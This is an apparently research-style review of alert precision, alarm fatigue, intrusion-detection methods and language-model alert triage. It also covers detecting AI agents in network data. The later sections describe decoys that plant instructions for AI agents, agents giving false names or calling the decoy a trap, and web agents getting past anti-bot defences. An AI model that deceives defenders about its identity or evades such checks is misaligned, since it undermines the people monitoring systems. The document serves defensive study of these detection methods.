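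Much of the fall in precision is arithmetic, however. A volunteer deciding which alarms to escalate is in effect a second detector, and its precision depends on how common true alarms are among those it receives. The first group's skill can be estimated from its mean scores. Let $f$ be the share of false alarms that its members escalated. They saw equal numbers of true and false alarms, so

$$0.80 = \frac{0.78}{0.78+f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.195$$

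If people with exactly this skill had judged the second group's alarms, their precision would have been

$$\frac{7 \times 0.78}{7 \times 0.78 + 43 \times 0.195} \approx 0.39$$

The second group's observed mean was 0.42, so the change in the mix of alarms is enough to explain the whole drop, even if no one became worse at the task.

This estimate is rough, because an average of individual precisions is not the same as the precision of an average person. Using the share of correct decisions instead gives $f \approx 0.28$ for the first group and predicts a precision of 0.31 for the second. The second group's scores imply that it escalated about 23% of false alarms, which is between the two estimates for the first group. Neither calculation gives any sign that having more false alarms made the volunteers worse at recognising them.

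Both groups judged the same number of alarms, so the extra time needs a different explanation. The paper suggests that the second group may have seen too few true alarms to learn what they looked like, or put more effort into checking. But the mix of true and false alarms could also be responsible here. The mean time per alarm was 15.6 seconds in the first group and 21.4 in the second, which is what we would expect if everyone spent about 8 seconds on a true alarm and 24 on a false one. False alarms may well take longer, because the volunteer has to find an innocent explanation. The paper does not compare the times for true and false alarms, so this remains a possibility.

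The sensitivity result is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm. The second group's mean was nine points lower, and each of its members saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

### What this implies for alarm fatigue

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) defines alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, roughly as the tendency of analysts to miss real attacks because false alerts overwhelm them. Evidence of fatigue would be a drop in the share of real attacks that the same analysts recognise, which the experiment did not establish. A fall in precision alone is not enough, since precision falls whenever real attacks become rarer.

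The experiment was also a poor test of fatigue. The sessions lasted under an hour, and the volunteers reported no more frustration or mental effort with 86% false alarms than with 50%, which Axelsson had proposed as the most that operators would tolerate. Real analysts do this work for months, often with far more than 86% of their alerts leading nowhere. In Sawyer and Hancock's earlier experiment on spotting malicious emails, which the paper mentions, performance suffered only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Fatigue could therefore be serious at the rates analysts face, even though it did not appear in this experiment.

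The best-known case of an ignored alarm is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Target's new detection system detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to headquarters, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the system, but one case cannot show whether false alarms were the reason.

Teams can also miss attacks because they run out of time. At the volunteers' slower pace of 21.4 seconds an alarm, the 13,764 daily alerts that NCSA's router did not handle would take 82 hours, but nine people working eight-hour days have only 72 hours. Grouping similar alerts would reduce the total, but a real investigation usually takes far longer than 21 seconds. More staff or fewer alerts would ease a shortage of time, but extra staff who read the same false alarms might become just as inattentive as their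 colleagues.

Newer field figures mostly describe this shortage. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations had up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. At a company studied by Uetz and colleagues, one of several security tools raised 15,060 alerts in a week, all from six rules. Automated triage may partly relieve the shortage, but *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that five approaches based on language models each missed at least 40% of attack-related alerts. A redesigned system missed 3.1%.

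Some teams have published figures from before and after they changed how they combine alerts. Uetz and colleagues cite one case in which the share of true positives rose from 7% to 33%, and another in which the share of false positives fell from 78% to 48%. They call this evidence anecdotal. It also doesn't settle the question of fatigue, because neither figure measures whether analysts then caught more of the real attacks.

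## Methods that raise precision, and what each costs

The odds that an alarm is correct are the prior odds of an attack multiplied by $T/F$, where $T$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false positive rate. A method can therefore raise precision by increasing $T$, lowering $F$, or increasing the base rate $\pi$ among the events it examines. Since $T$ cannot exceed 1, most useful methods raise $\pi$ or lower $F$. The drawback is usually missed attacks, later alarms, or coverage of fewer kinds of attack.

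### Waiting for more evidence

One failed connection is weak evidence of an attack, because anyone can follow a dead link. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a detector, threshold random walk, that adds up such evidence to catch port scans. It tracks each outside source separately and records whether the source's first connection to each local address succeeds.

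Scanners do not know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail. The model assumes that harmless sources succeed 80% of the time and scanners 20%. A failure is then $0.8/0.2 = 4$ times as likely to come from a scanner, and a success is a quarter as likely. If the attempts are independent, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = 4^{\,\text{failures} - \text{successes}}$$

The detector flags the source when the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ reaches an upper threshold equal to the desired detection rate divided by the tolerated false positive rate. For rates of 99% and 1%, the threshold is 99. Three straight failures raise $\Lambda$ to only 64, but a fourth raises it to 256, which crosses the threshold. Four straight successes lower $\Lambda$ below 1/99, and the detector clears the source.

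This threshold limits false positives because any sequence of attempts that takes the ratio to 99 is at least 99 times as probable for a scanner as for a harmless source. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives $T \ge 99F$. Since $T$ cannot exceed 1, $F$ is at most about 1%.

A stricter threshold may prevent fewer false positives than calculated, because the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and a harmless source often fails repeatedly for one reason. Under that assumption, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 needs a threshold of about 99,000, which nine straight failures would pass. In a day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the detector flagged 33 harmless sources. Of these, 29 were web crawlers, which can follow many broken links, or proxies, which relay other people's requests. Five more failures from a crawler with an outdated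 list would add almost no evidence that it was malicious.

Jung and colleagues compared their detector with two widely used programs. Bro, since renamed Zeek, flagged a source after it tried 20 addresses, and Snort flagged one after it tried five addresses within a minute.

| | Threshold random walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Detection rate | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
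| Mean addresses tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The detector's precision is high largely because scanners were common in the comparison, making up 22% of the sources, which had each tried at least four addresses. If one such source in 1,000 were a scanner, the same detector's precision would be about 8%. The labels also favour the detector. Of the 813 sources counted as scanners, 692 got that label because at least 80% of the addresses they tried had failed to respond, which is nearly what the detector measures. Jung and colleagues admit that the argument is "nearly circular".

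The method detects only attackers who have to guess. An intruder with a stolen password succeeds at the first attempt, and a scan divided among many sources may produce too few attempts from each for the detector to reach a decision. The method also needs more attempts when scanners and harmless sources behave more alike. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time, as they might on a densely used network, the expected number of attempts before a decision would rise from 5.4 to 11.8. Harmless failures become more common where machines come and go, and *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) addresses this problem. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applies the same kind of test to how quickly a machine contacts new destinations.

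Adding up suspicious events over a longer period gives harmless ones more time to accumulate. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and about 415,000 log events a day. Each suspicious event added to a risk score for the people and machines involved, and the score then decayed. Increasing the score's half-life from one hour to 24 raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day.

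### Requiring detectors to agree

Raising an alarm only when two detectors flag the same event also lowers $F$. Suppose each has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.01. The last column assumes one attack in 50,000 events, as in Axelsson's installation.

| Rule | $T$ | $F$ | $T/F$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.16% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.64 | 0.0001 | 6,400 | 11% |
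| Both, when the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 0.64 | 0.005 | 128 | 0.26% |

When an alert requires two detectors to agree and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 80 times higher than with the first detector alone, but 16 more attacks in every 100 are missed. If the second detector also fires on half of the first's false alarms, and detections remain independent, the ratio is only 1.6 times higher for the same number of missed attacks. Detectors that read the same flow records are likely to raise false alarms on the same backup. A buyer cannot calculate the improvement from each product's separate error rates and has to run both on the same harmless traffic.

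Tsegai and colleagues measured the overlap between five ways of using a language model to investigate alerts. All five used GPT-4.1 and could search the same records. Of the 225 alerts caused by attacks, only 32 were flagged by all five methods and 26 were flagged by none. Escalating an alert only if all five methods flagged it would have eliminated false alarms but caught only 14% of the attack alerts. Escalating an alert if any method flagged it would have caught 88% of them, but would also have passed on 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

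The five methods' detections were far from independent. The methods caught 46.5% of attack alerts on average, so if their detections had been independent, all five would have agreed on at most five attacks, but they agreed on 32. With this much overlap, requiring agreement misses fewer attacks than it would with independent detectors, but adding detectors also finds fewer additional attacks.

A rule that combines many weak indicators can be much less strict than it looks. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks people against 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. The chance that an innocent person matches 15 indicators chosen in advance is about $3 \times 10^{-35}$. But if matching any 15 is enough, the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, and about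 226 in a million innocent people match at least 15. On Axelsson's 100,000 daily events, that rate would produce about 23 false alarms a day.

Correlation between indicators makes false positives much more likely. Suppose the indicators come in 100 groups of ten, and all ten in a group always match together. The mean is still 5 matches, but an innocent person needs only two matching groups to reach 15, and about 9% of innocent people would do so.

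### The ING ensemble

A learning algorithm can instead set the weight given to each detector. In *Finding Harmony in the Noise* (2024), Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues from ING Bank and Delft University of Technology used this approach in an organisation with more than 50,000 employees, combining alerts from four security systems with records of web use. The model classifies all the data for one employee on one day together. In validation, it detected all 592 attacks and raised 2 false alarms on 11,123 harmless user-days. The best of six hand-written scoring rules detected 259 attacks and raised 5 false alarms.

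Almost all of the 592 attacks in the validation set were artificial. The organisation's red team, employees who attack their own company to test its defences, had produced 12 attack days. The researchers blended these to generate 2,940 more before splitting the data into training and validation sets. The validation set therefore contained two or three real attack days and nearly 590 blends, many of them close to examples the model had trained on.

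The two false positives are more informative because the harmless days were real, and they imply a false positive rate of 0.018%. Before the researchers added artificial attacks, 12 of 55,627 user-days were attacks. At that base rate, precision would be about 55% even with perfect detection, compared with 99.7% in validation.

Roelofs and colleagues also tested the model on a later month with no artificial data. That month had four attack days, all from one exercise on one workstation. The model caught the third and fourth days but missed the first two, when the red team was only looking around and set off three alerts on the first day and two on the second. Roelofs and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the model raised that month.

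They report that the system, now in regular use, usually raises two or three alerts a day. The test month had about 1,000 user-days per calendar day, so the false-alarm rate from validation would produce one false alarm every five or six days. If most of the alerts are false, the false-alarm rate in regular use is more than ten times higher. However, the system may cover more people now, and some alerts may be real attacks or exercises. Two or three alerts a day is still a light workload for such a large organisation.

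The design would probably transfer to another company, but its results probably would not. The model learned from four products, a local list of important alerts and one red team's habits. It also needed good labels. False positives rose from 2 to 31 when the researchers trained it on the cases that first-line analysts had escalated instead of the incident response team's final verdicts. A firm without a red team may have no attack days to train on. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that other organisations may get different results, and that four attack samples are too few to determine the model's true performance.

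### Watching places where nobody should be

Honeypots and unused addresses change $\pi$. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, and an unused address is not assigned to any machine. Legitimate users have no reason to contact either, so defenders do not need a model of normal traffic.

In a hypothetical office network, the decoys receive one harmless contact a week, and an intruder touches one about once a month. Nearly one alarm in five is then real, without any statistical analysis.

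Some harmless contacts remain. People mistype addresses, software keeps trying a server that has moved, and the company's own security team scans the network to list its machines. Jung and colleagues point out that, on the open internet, some search engines scan ports to find web servers to index, and researchers run similar surveys. Unused addresses also receive replies to traffic they never sent, because attackers forge sender addresses. A honeypot can filter out some forgeries by answering and checking whether the other side completes the connection.

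The usefulness of an alarm also depends on where the sensor is. Only about 4% of the Berkeley laboratory's 131,836 addresses were in use, so a sensor on the rest would have recorded enormous numbers of scans. Nearly all of its alarms would have been correct but useless, because threshold random walk already found almost 14,000 scanning sources a day and the laboratory could not block thousands of them. A decoy inside the network raises far fewer alarms, and each one suggests that somebody may already have got in.

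The main cost is coverage, because decoys reveal nothing about an attacker who never touches one. If a share $d$ of a network's addresses are decoys and an intruder tries $k$ addresses at random, the chance of touching at least one decoy is

$$1-(1-d)^k$$

If 5% of targets are decoys, an intruder choosing at random has a 40% chance of hitting at least one in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The intruder at NCSA who tried 250 machines in five seconds would almost certainly have hit one. Decoys would not detect an intruder who uses a stolen account to log in only to the one server that matters.

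### Asking a narrower question

A detector for one behaviour can use a comparison that would make no sense for traffic in general. In Canale's simulation, every pipeline with a manageable number of alerts missed attackers who copied whole databases. Canale then added a baseline for each user, table and hour of the day, and similar baselines for data copied between sites. With these additions, the recommended pipeline found 29 of 39 such thefts with no extra false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 thefts carried out by copying data between sites. Canale added these baselines after the simulation had revealed the gap, so the result shows how well a targeted fix can work but not how well it would find a new kind of theft.

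Narrow detectors miss many attacks outside their scope. Ten of the simulation's 26 attack types were written after Canale had tuned the rules. The tuned rules' detection rate was 22% on these, compared with 85% on the older types. Writing a rule for a new attack also takes time. Li, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *GRIDAI*, cite the WannaCry worm of 2017, for which detection rules were not widely distributed until 11 days after the vulnerability was disclosed. They use language models to write and repair rules automatically, which could shorten that delay, though somebody still has to capture an example of the attack first.

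Choosing features more carefully is a milder way to narrow a detector. *BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026) ranks features by how far their average values in attacks are from their average in harmless traffic. Compared with a similar earlier method, this lowered the false positive rate by 15% to 23% on two test sets in which most traffic was hostile. It had no advantage on a mostly harmless dataset, which is closer to a real network. Even a 23% cut in $F$ multiplies the odds that an alert is a real attack by only 1.3.

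### Setting the threshold statistically

Designers can also derive the threshold from a target for false alarms instead of choosing it by eye. As with any threshold, fewer false alarms mean more missed attacks.

False discovery control aims at precision directly. Its usual form, published by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg in 1995, begins by giving each event a $p$-value, the share of harmless events that would score at least as high. The designer chooses $q$, the largest acceptable average share of false alarms. With $m$ events sorted from the smallest $p$-value upwards, the procedure finds the largest $k$ for which

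$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and flags the first $k$ events. For 100,000 events a day and $q = 0.5$, flagging two events requires the second-smallest $p$-value to be no more than one in 100,000, which is Axelsson's requirement again. Estimating $p$-values that small takes a very large sample of harmless traffic. A detector without strong enough evidence simply raises no alarm.

The guarantee assumes that the $p$-values are correct and that events are independent, or dependent only in certain ways. It also holds only on average over many days. On a day without attacks, every alarm is false, so $q = 0.5$ allows false alarms on up to half of such days. A stricter standard limits the chance of any false alarm. Keeping that chance to 5% over 100,000 events requires a false positive rate of about one in two million.

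Extreme value theory estimates how often harmless traffic will reach scores that are rare or absent in the sample. For many distributions, the part above a high level $u$ approximately follows one family of curves:

$$P(X > x) \approx p_u\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $p_u$ is the share of scores above $u$, $\sigma$ is a scale, and $\xi$ describes how heavy the tail is. The designer fits $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to the highest scores and solves for the $x$ that gives the desired false positive rate.

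The threshold is sensitive to $\xi$. Suppose 1% of harmless scores exceed $u$ and the designer wants only one in 100,000 to raise an alarm. If $\xi$ is 0.4, the threshold should be $37\sigma$ above $u$. A designer who estimates 0.3 would set it at $23\sigma$ above $u$ and get three times as many false alarms as intended. An error that large would be fairly unusual with 1,000 independent scores above $u$, but related events that arrive in bursts provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. The method also assumes that the sample contains no attacks and that future traffic has the same tail.

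Field and test data cast doubt on that last assumption. Canale trained a classifier of program files and set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. In two of the next eleven months, the actual rates were 0.35% and 0.62%, although the classifier still ranked files very well, with an area under the ROC curve that never fell below 0.9986. A small error in the threshold can also add many false positives. When Roelofs and colleagues lowered the threshold of their best hand-written rule from 8.5 points to 8, false positives rose from 5 to hundreds.

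### Grouping and ranking alerts

The remaining methods process alerts without changing the detectors. Grouping combines alerts that share a cause, so that a thousand of them need only one investigation. DeepCASE, described in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025), examines each alert together with earlier alerts about the same machine. It groups similar sequences, and an analyst labels a sample from each group. A new alert close to a group automatically gets that group's label. An alert goes to the analyst if it is of an unknown type, is far from every group, or has a context that the model cannot interpret with sufficient confidence.

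Grouping similar alerts saves repeated work, but an attack whose alerts resemble a harmless group is labeled harmless too. Teuwen and colleagues tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from an educational institution. The five weeks of data contained no real incidents, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts, or about one in 40,000. This imbalance made the classifications and explanations worse, though switching off noisy rules first could improve them. Grouping therefore works best after a team has cleaned up its rules, but that cleanup can leave lasting gaps like those Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found.

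Ranking puts the most suspicious cases first. Canale gives each alert a weight $w$ that depends on its severity $s$ and on how many times a day its rule fires, $f$, and then updates the risk $r$ of the person or machine concerned:

$$w = \frac{s}{1+f/10}, \qquad r \leftarrow 1-(1-r)(1-w)$$

An alert of severity 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but 0.08 if it fires 90 times a day. Two of the rare alerts in quick succession raise the risk from zero to 0.93, above the alarm threshold of 0.7, while two of the frequent ones raise it to 0.15. Discounting frequent alerts this heavily produced 30 false positives a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount, and the detection rate was 62% in both cases.

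Discounting frequent alerts hides attacks that look like a common event. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, "new program" became a frequent alert, and detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

With false positives limited to ten a day, linking related accounts and machines raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems. But it also spread each attack over more cases for analysts to open.

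### Triage by language models

A language model that decides which alerts reach an analyst is a second detector behind the first, so its detection rate and false positive rate multiply with the first detector's. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a simple model to show the trade-off for a human reviewer. As the share of alerts that an analyst can check rises from 12% to 100%, the false positive rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7% and the detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%, which raises the likelihood ratio from about 8 to 126. The final detection rate is the system's 98.4% multiplied by the analyst's 90%, which assumes that the two make independent errors. That assumption is doubtful if the detector's false alarms also look convincing to a person.

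Language models are better suited to triaging alerts than to reading raw traffic. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model descriptions of flows along with similar past examples. The model scored a macro F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.68 for a decision-tree method on the same flows.

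Small tests give only rough estimates of how well language models separate real alerts from false ones, even when the results look excellent. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alerts from CIC-IDS2017 and recognised four of the five real ones. With only 30 false alerts, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 10%, and five real alerts are too few to estimate the detection rate well. On another dataset, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised every real alert and dismissed 46 of 50 false ones.

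Tsegai and colleagues used a larger test of 1,247 alerts. Records of the investigations suggest that their five initial methods missed so many attacks because the models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. The basic method dismissed 80% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 28% when a search returned something. Asking a model to review its own decision introduced more errors than it corrected. One form of self-review corrected 16 and introduced 79, and another corrected 25 and introduced 132.

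In the redesigned system, AIDA, one agent investigates and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA dismisses an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other methods. *CORTEX* (2025) reports fewer false positives from several cooperating agents than from one.

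AIDA's precision was about 95% in a test where 18% of the alerts came from attacks. Its error rates imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 85, so if one alert in 13,000 came from an attack, as at NCSA, precision would be below 1%. The test was also unusually easy in one respect, because two alert rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, while AIDA missed seven. Nobody could have known this beforehand, but the test therefore cannot show how AIDA would handle a rule that fires on both attacks and harmless activity.

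Canale counted attacks lost instead of alerts closed, which is closer to what a defender cares about. The figures come from a two-day simulation in which the earlier stages had detected 39 of 73 attacks:

| Triage | Attacks still detected | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 32.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
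| Gemini 4, with tools to investigate | 41% | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

Gemini 4 alone removed 90% of false positives and raised the precision of the alerts from 57% to 88%. Whether that is worth missing 12 attacks depends on what the analysts would have done with the 29 false alarms a day that it removed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit by defining the aim of alert filtering as suppressing at least a required share of alerts while missing as few attacks as possible.

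Restricting which alerts the model can dismiss reduced the number of attacks missed. In Canale's recommended pipeline, the riskiest alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss the others only when it reports high confidence. Over three simulated periods, Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without missing any of the 127 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, though only 25 of those attacks depended on its decision. Over three new periods, it missed four attacks.

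The same pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of other attacks. The simulation also made detection easier than it would be in practice, with complete logs and about 49 attacks a day on a company of 200 people. On 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's pipelines found the red team's activity only once within the alert budget. Those records came from a single source, so the pipelines had little to combine.

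## How far AI-driven activity can be told apart in network data

An analyst can establish that an alert is real without learning whether an AI agent caused it. (An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with little human direction.) Early warning of AI-driven attacks depends on three separate questions about each source of traffic: whether it is automated, whether a language model is directing it, and whether it is dangerous. The answers vary independently:

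| Activity | Automated? | Directed by a language model? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | Yes | No | No |
| Botnet guessing passwords | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person using a stolen password | No | No | Yes |
| AI shopping assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent testing a company's defences with permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent breaking into the same company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

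Simple automation is easy to recognise. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, included three ordinary web crawlers in their tests and identified every crawl from connection details alone. AI agents are harder to recognise because many operate a real browser. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to sites protected by common anti-bot defences. Two got past every defence, including puzzles designed to keep machines out.

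### Signals of a language model

A web agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model a picture or a text version of the current page, the model picks the next action, and the software carries it out. Outsiders cannot see the model, so they have to infer its presence from side effects of this loop and from the software around it.

The earliest signal is the connection fingerprint. A browser opens an encrypted connection with an unencrypted message, readable by a network monitor, that lists the encryption methods it supports. The list depends on the software, so a fingerprint, a short code computed from the list, can help identify the program. JA4 is a widely used example. But the fingerprint describes the browser, not whoever is controlling it. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running on a user's own computer often had the same fingerprints as browsers operated by people, while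 most agents running in the cloud had distinctive ones. Kang and colleagues found that the agents fell into two groups by the order in which they listed encryption methods, but they attribute this to the machines hosting the agents, not to the agents.

Browser fingerprints are more detailed, because a website can run a script that reads the visitor's screen size, number of processor cores and many other settings. In Fayolle's data, only ChatGPT Agent had a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, and it reported 13 processor cores. Contradictory headers can also reveal an agent. In 89% of its requests, the agent Browser Use sent a combination of headers that Kang and colleagues say no real browser would produce. A website's operator can collect all of this, but a monitor elsewhere on the network usually cannot, because encryption hides it.

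An agent pauses while its model computes the next action. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, often found gaps of two to three seconds between an agent's mouse movements. The pattern varies by product. In Kang's tests, ChatGPT's agent sent requests in short bursts with long waits between them, while Claude's sent them quickly and regularly. Pauses also depend on the task and the model's speed, and people pause too. Using only timing, Kang's classifier was worse at recognising people than at recognising any agent or crawler.

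The order of requests and actions can reveal how an agent plans. Kang and colleagues asked each agent to visit seven pages in a fixed order. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, probably because they listed the pages before starting. Only two clicked a button that appeared when the pointer moved over a panel. Such habits distinguish agents very well in a fixed test, but a software update could remove them.

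### Two tests on web agents

Both studies first appeared in June 2026. Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 usable visits to their decoy websites from six agents, six conventional tools and people. They trained a classifier on a random 80% of the visits (leaving out the simplest tools) and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and 90 crawler sessions. They trained on 29 sessions of each kind, tested on the remaining one, and rotated until they had tested every session.

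These are the shares of visits or sessions that each classifier attributed to the right source:

| Evidence | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% | – |
| Connection fingerprint | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Address and connection fingerprint | 80.6% | – |
| HTTP headers | – | 82.0% |
| Browser fingerprint, including headers | 93.1% | – |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.7% |
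| Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour | – | 100% |
| All evidence | 99.3% | 100% |

For network monitoring, the most relevant figure is probably the 80.6% for address and connection together, since a monitor can see both without access to the website. The remaining errors mainly involved agents on the researchers' own computers, which shared an address and often a browser with human visitors. (The table counts mistaking one agent for another as an error, so the classifiers may be better at the simpler task of separating agents from people.)

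Neither study tested an agent missing from its training data. These classifiers have to assign a new agent to one of the categories they know, which could be "human". Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not test new versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to decline as agents change. Fayolle and colleagues also ran their classifier on unsolicited visits collected over several months and found no clear matches with the agents they had studied. This result is mildly reassuring about false positives, but most of those visitors were simple crawlers that never ran the fingerprinting script.

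The human samples are a bigger weakness. Fayolle and colleagues made all 40 human visits themselves from two computers, and Kang's 30 participants all used a laptop belonging to the researchers. A classifier could therefore identify the human visits partly by the machines they came from. Real visitors use thousands of combinations of phones, browsers and networks.

Even if the human visits had been representative, there were too few to establish a useful false positive rate. Suppose the classifier mistook none of Fayolle's 40 human visits for an agent. By the same calculation as for harmless flows, its true false positive rate could still be 7.2%. For Kang's 30 people the limit is 9.5%. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, provides a realistic base rate of 0.2%. Assuming that the detector catches every agent, the lowest precision consistent with Fayolle's result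 is

$$\frac{0.002}{0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.072} \approx 2.7\%$$

and with Kang's it is 2.1%. The true precision may be far higher, but these experiments cannot show it. To establish a precision of at least 50% at this base rate, a test would need about 1,500 independent human visits without a single false positive. This calculation concerns only whether a visitor is an AI agent, and almost all of the agents it finds would be harmless.

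Detection is even harder early in a session. After three requests, Kang's combined classifier had a macro F1-score of just over 60%, compared with 100% for complete sessions. Timing did especially poorly, at around 30%, because a few requests are not enough to show a pattern. Short human visits cause a similar problem. Akamai found that the people its model misclassified as agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave, which is a very common way to use a website.

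### Planted text and decoy services

A defender who controls a decoy can also provoke a response that helps identify the visitor. The simplest method is to plant an instruction in text the visitor will read, such as a server's greeting. An ordinary attack script ignores the instruction, but a language model may follow it. A curious person might follow it too, so a second test is useful.

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, used this method in 2024 on a honeypot that imitated a server with remote login. According to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the project's own account, the honeypot recorded 7,584,034 interactions in its first three months. Eight visitors responded to the planted text as an AI agent would, but only one of them also passed a second test, based on timing. The project put the share of AI attacks at about 0.0001%.

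This figure is now mainly of historical interest, and it is a poor estimate of the base rate even for 2024. It is the number of agents divided by the number of interactions, but one attacker can produce thousands of interactions. It also leaves out any agent that ignored the planted text.

Newer models are better at recognising text planted to expose them. In November 2026, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a decoy containing a request to identify themselves. None gave its real name in 30 runs, and all five recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate them. In 12 of the 21 runs that suited this analysis, the agent went on to call the machine a honeypot or trap. The agents still sent 27 replies to the address in the planted text, with empty messages or false names. A false name does not identify the model, but it is evidence that a language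 model read the request. The drawback is that the attacker now knows about the decoy.

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that ask for identifying information as part of an ordinary procedure. To obtain some fake credentials, for example, the visitor has to name the model it uses and write a short record of a planned change. One decoy obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs, and none of the agents treated the request as hostile during the attack.

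If the visitor gives no usable name, a classifier compares short character sequences in its text with samples from known models. Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model's commands, from technical behavior such as how long it waits for a slow reply.

The main test covered 15 models, four harnesses and seven attack tasks. On the two decoys that collected both names and writing, the method identified the correct model in 90% to 92% of runs. Using writing alone, it was correct in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with 7% for guessing. In a separate test, it identified the correct harness in 92% of runs.

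These results held up when Pasquini and colleagues left one harness or one kind of task out of the training data. They did not leave out any models, so they did not test how the writing classifier handles a new one. A stated name can still reveal an unfamiliar model. In a small deployment on the internet, the researchers used a decoy to identify DeepSeek-V4.1 running in a harness they had not studied.

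When the researchers told agents to conceal their identity, the accuracy of stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%, and a revised rule for combining stated names with the classifier's results brought overall accuracy back to 79%. That rule rejected names of models for which the researchers had no writing samples, and all the false names in the test happened to be names of such models.

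The study has no false positive rate because every visitor in the main test was an attacking AI agent. It included no human attackers, ordinary scripts or harmless software, so nobody can calculate how precisely the method distinguishes AI agents from them. The writing classifier always picks the most similar known model, so it would attribute even a change record filled in by a person to one of those models. The same gap affects Trace, an earlier system that Pasquini and colleagues describe. Trace named the correct family of models in 98% of sessions, but it chose among seven models in a single scenario.

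The missing figure matters less on a decoy than on a working server, because few harmless visitors touch a decoy. An alarm there can be worth investigating whether or not the visitor is an AI agent, and identifying the model is useful mainly for tracking which tools attackers use.

### Finding the tools instead of the traffic

Defenders can also look for the servers that run attacking agents. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, now checks daily for 15 AI attack frameworks, which are programs that let language models search for and exploit weaknesses with little human involvement. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November 2026, up from just under 3,700 the day before. A framework called ARTEX made up around 70% of the total on most days.

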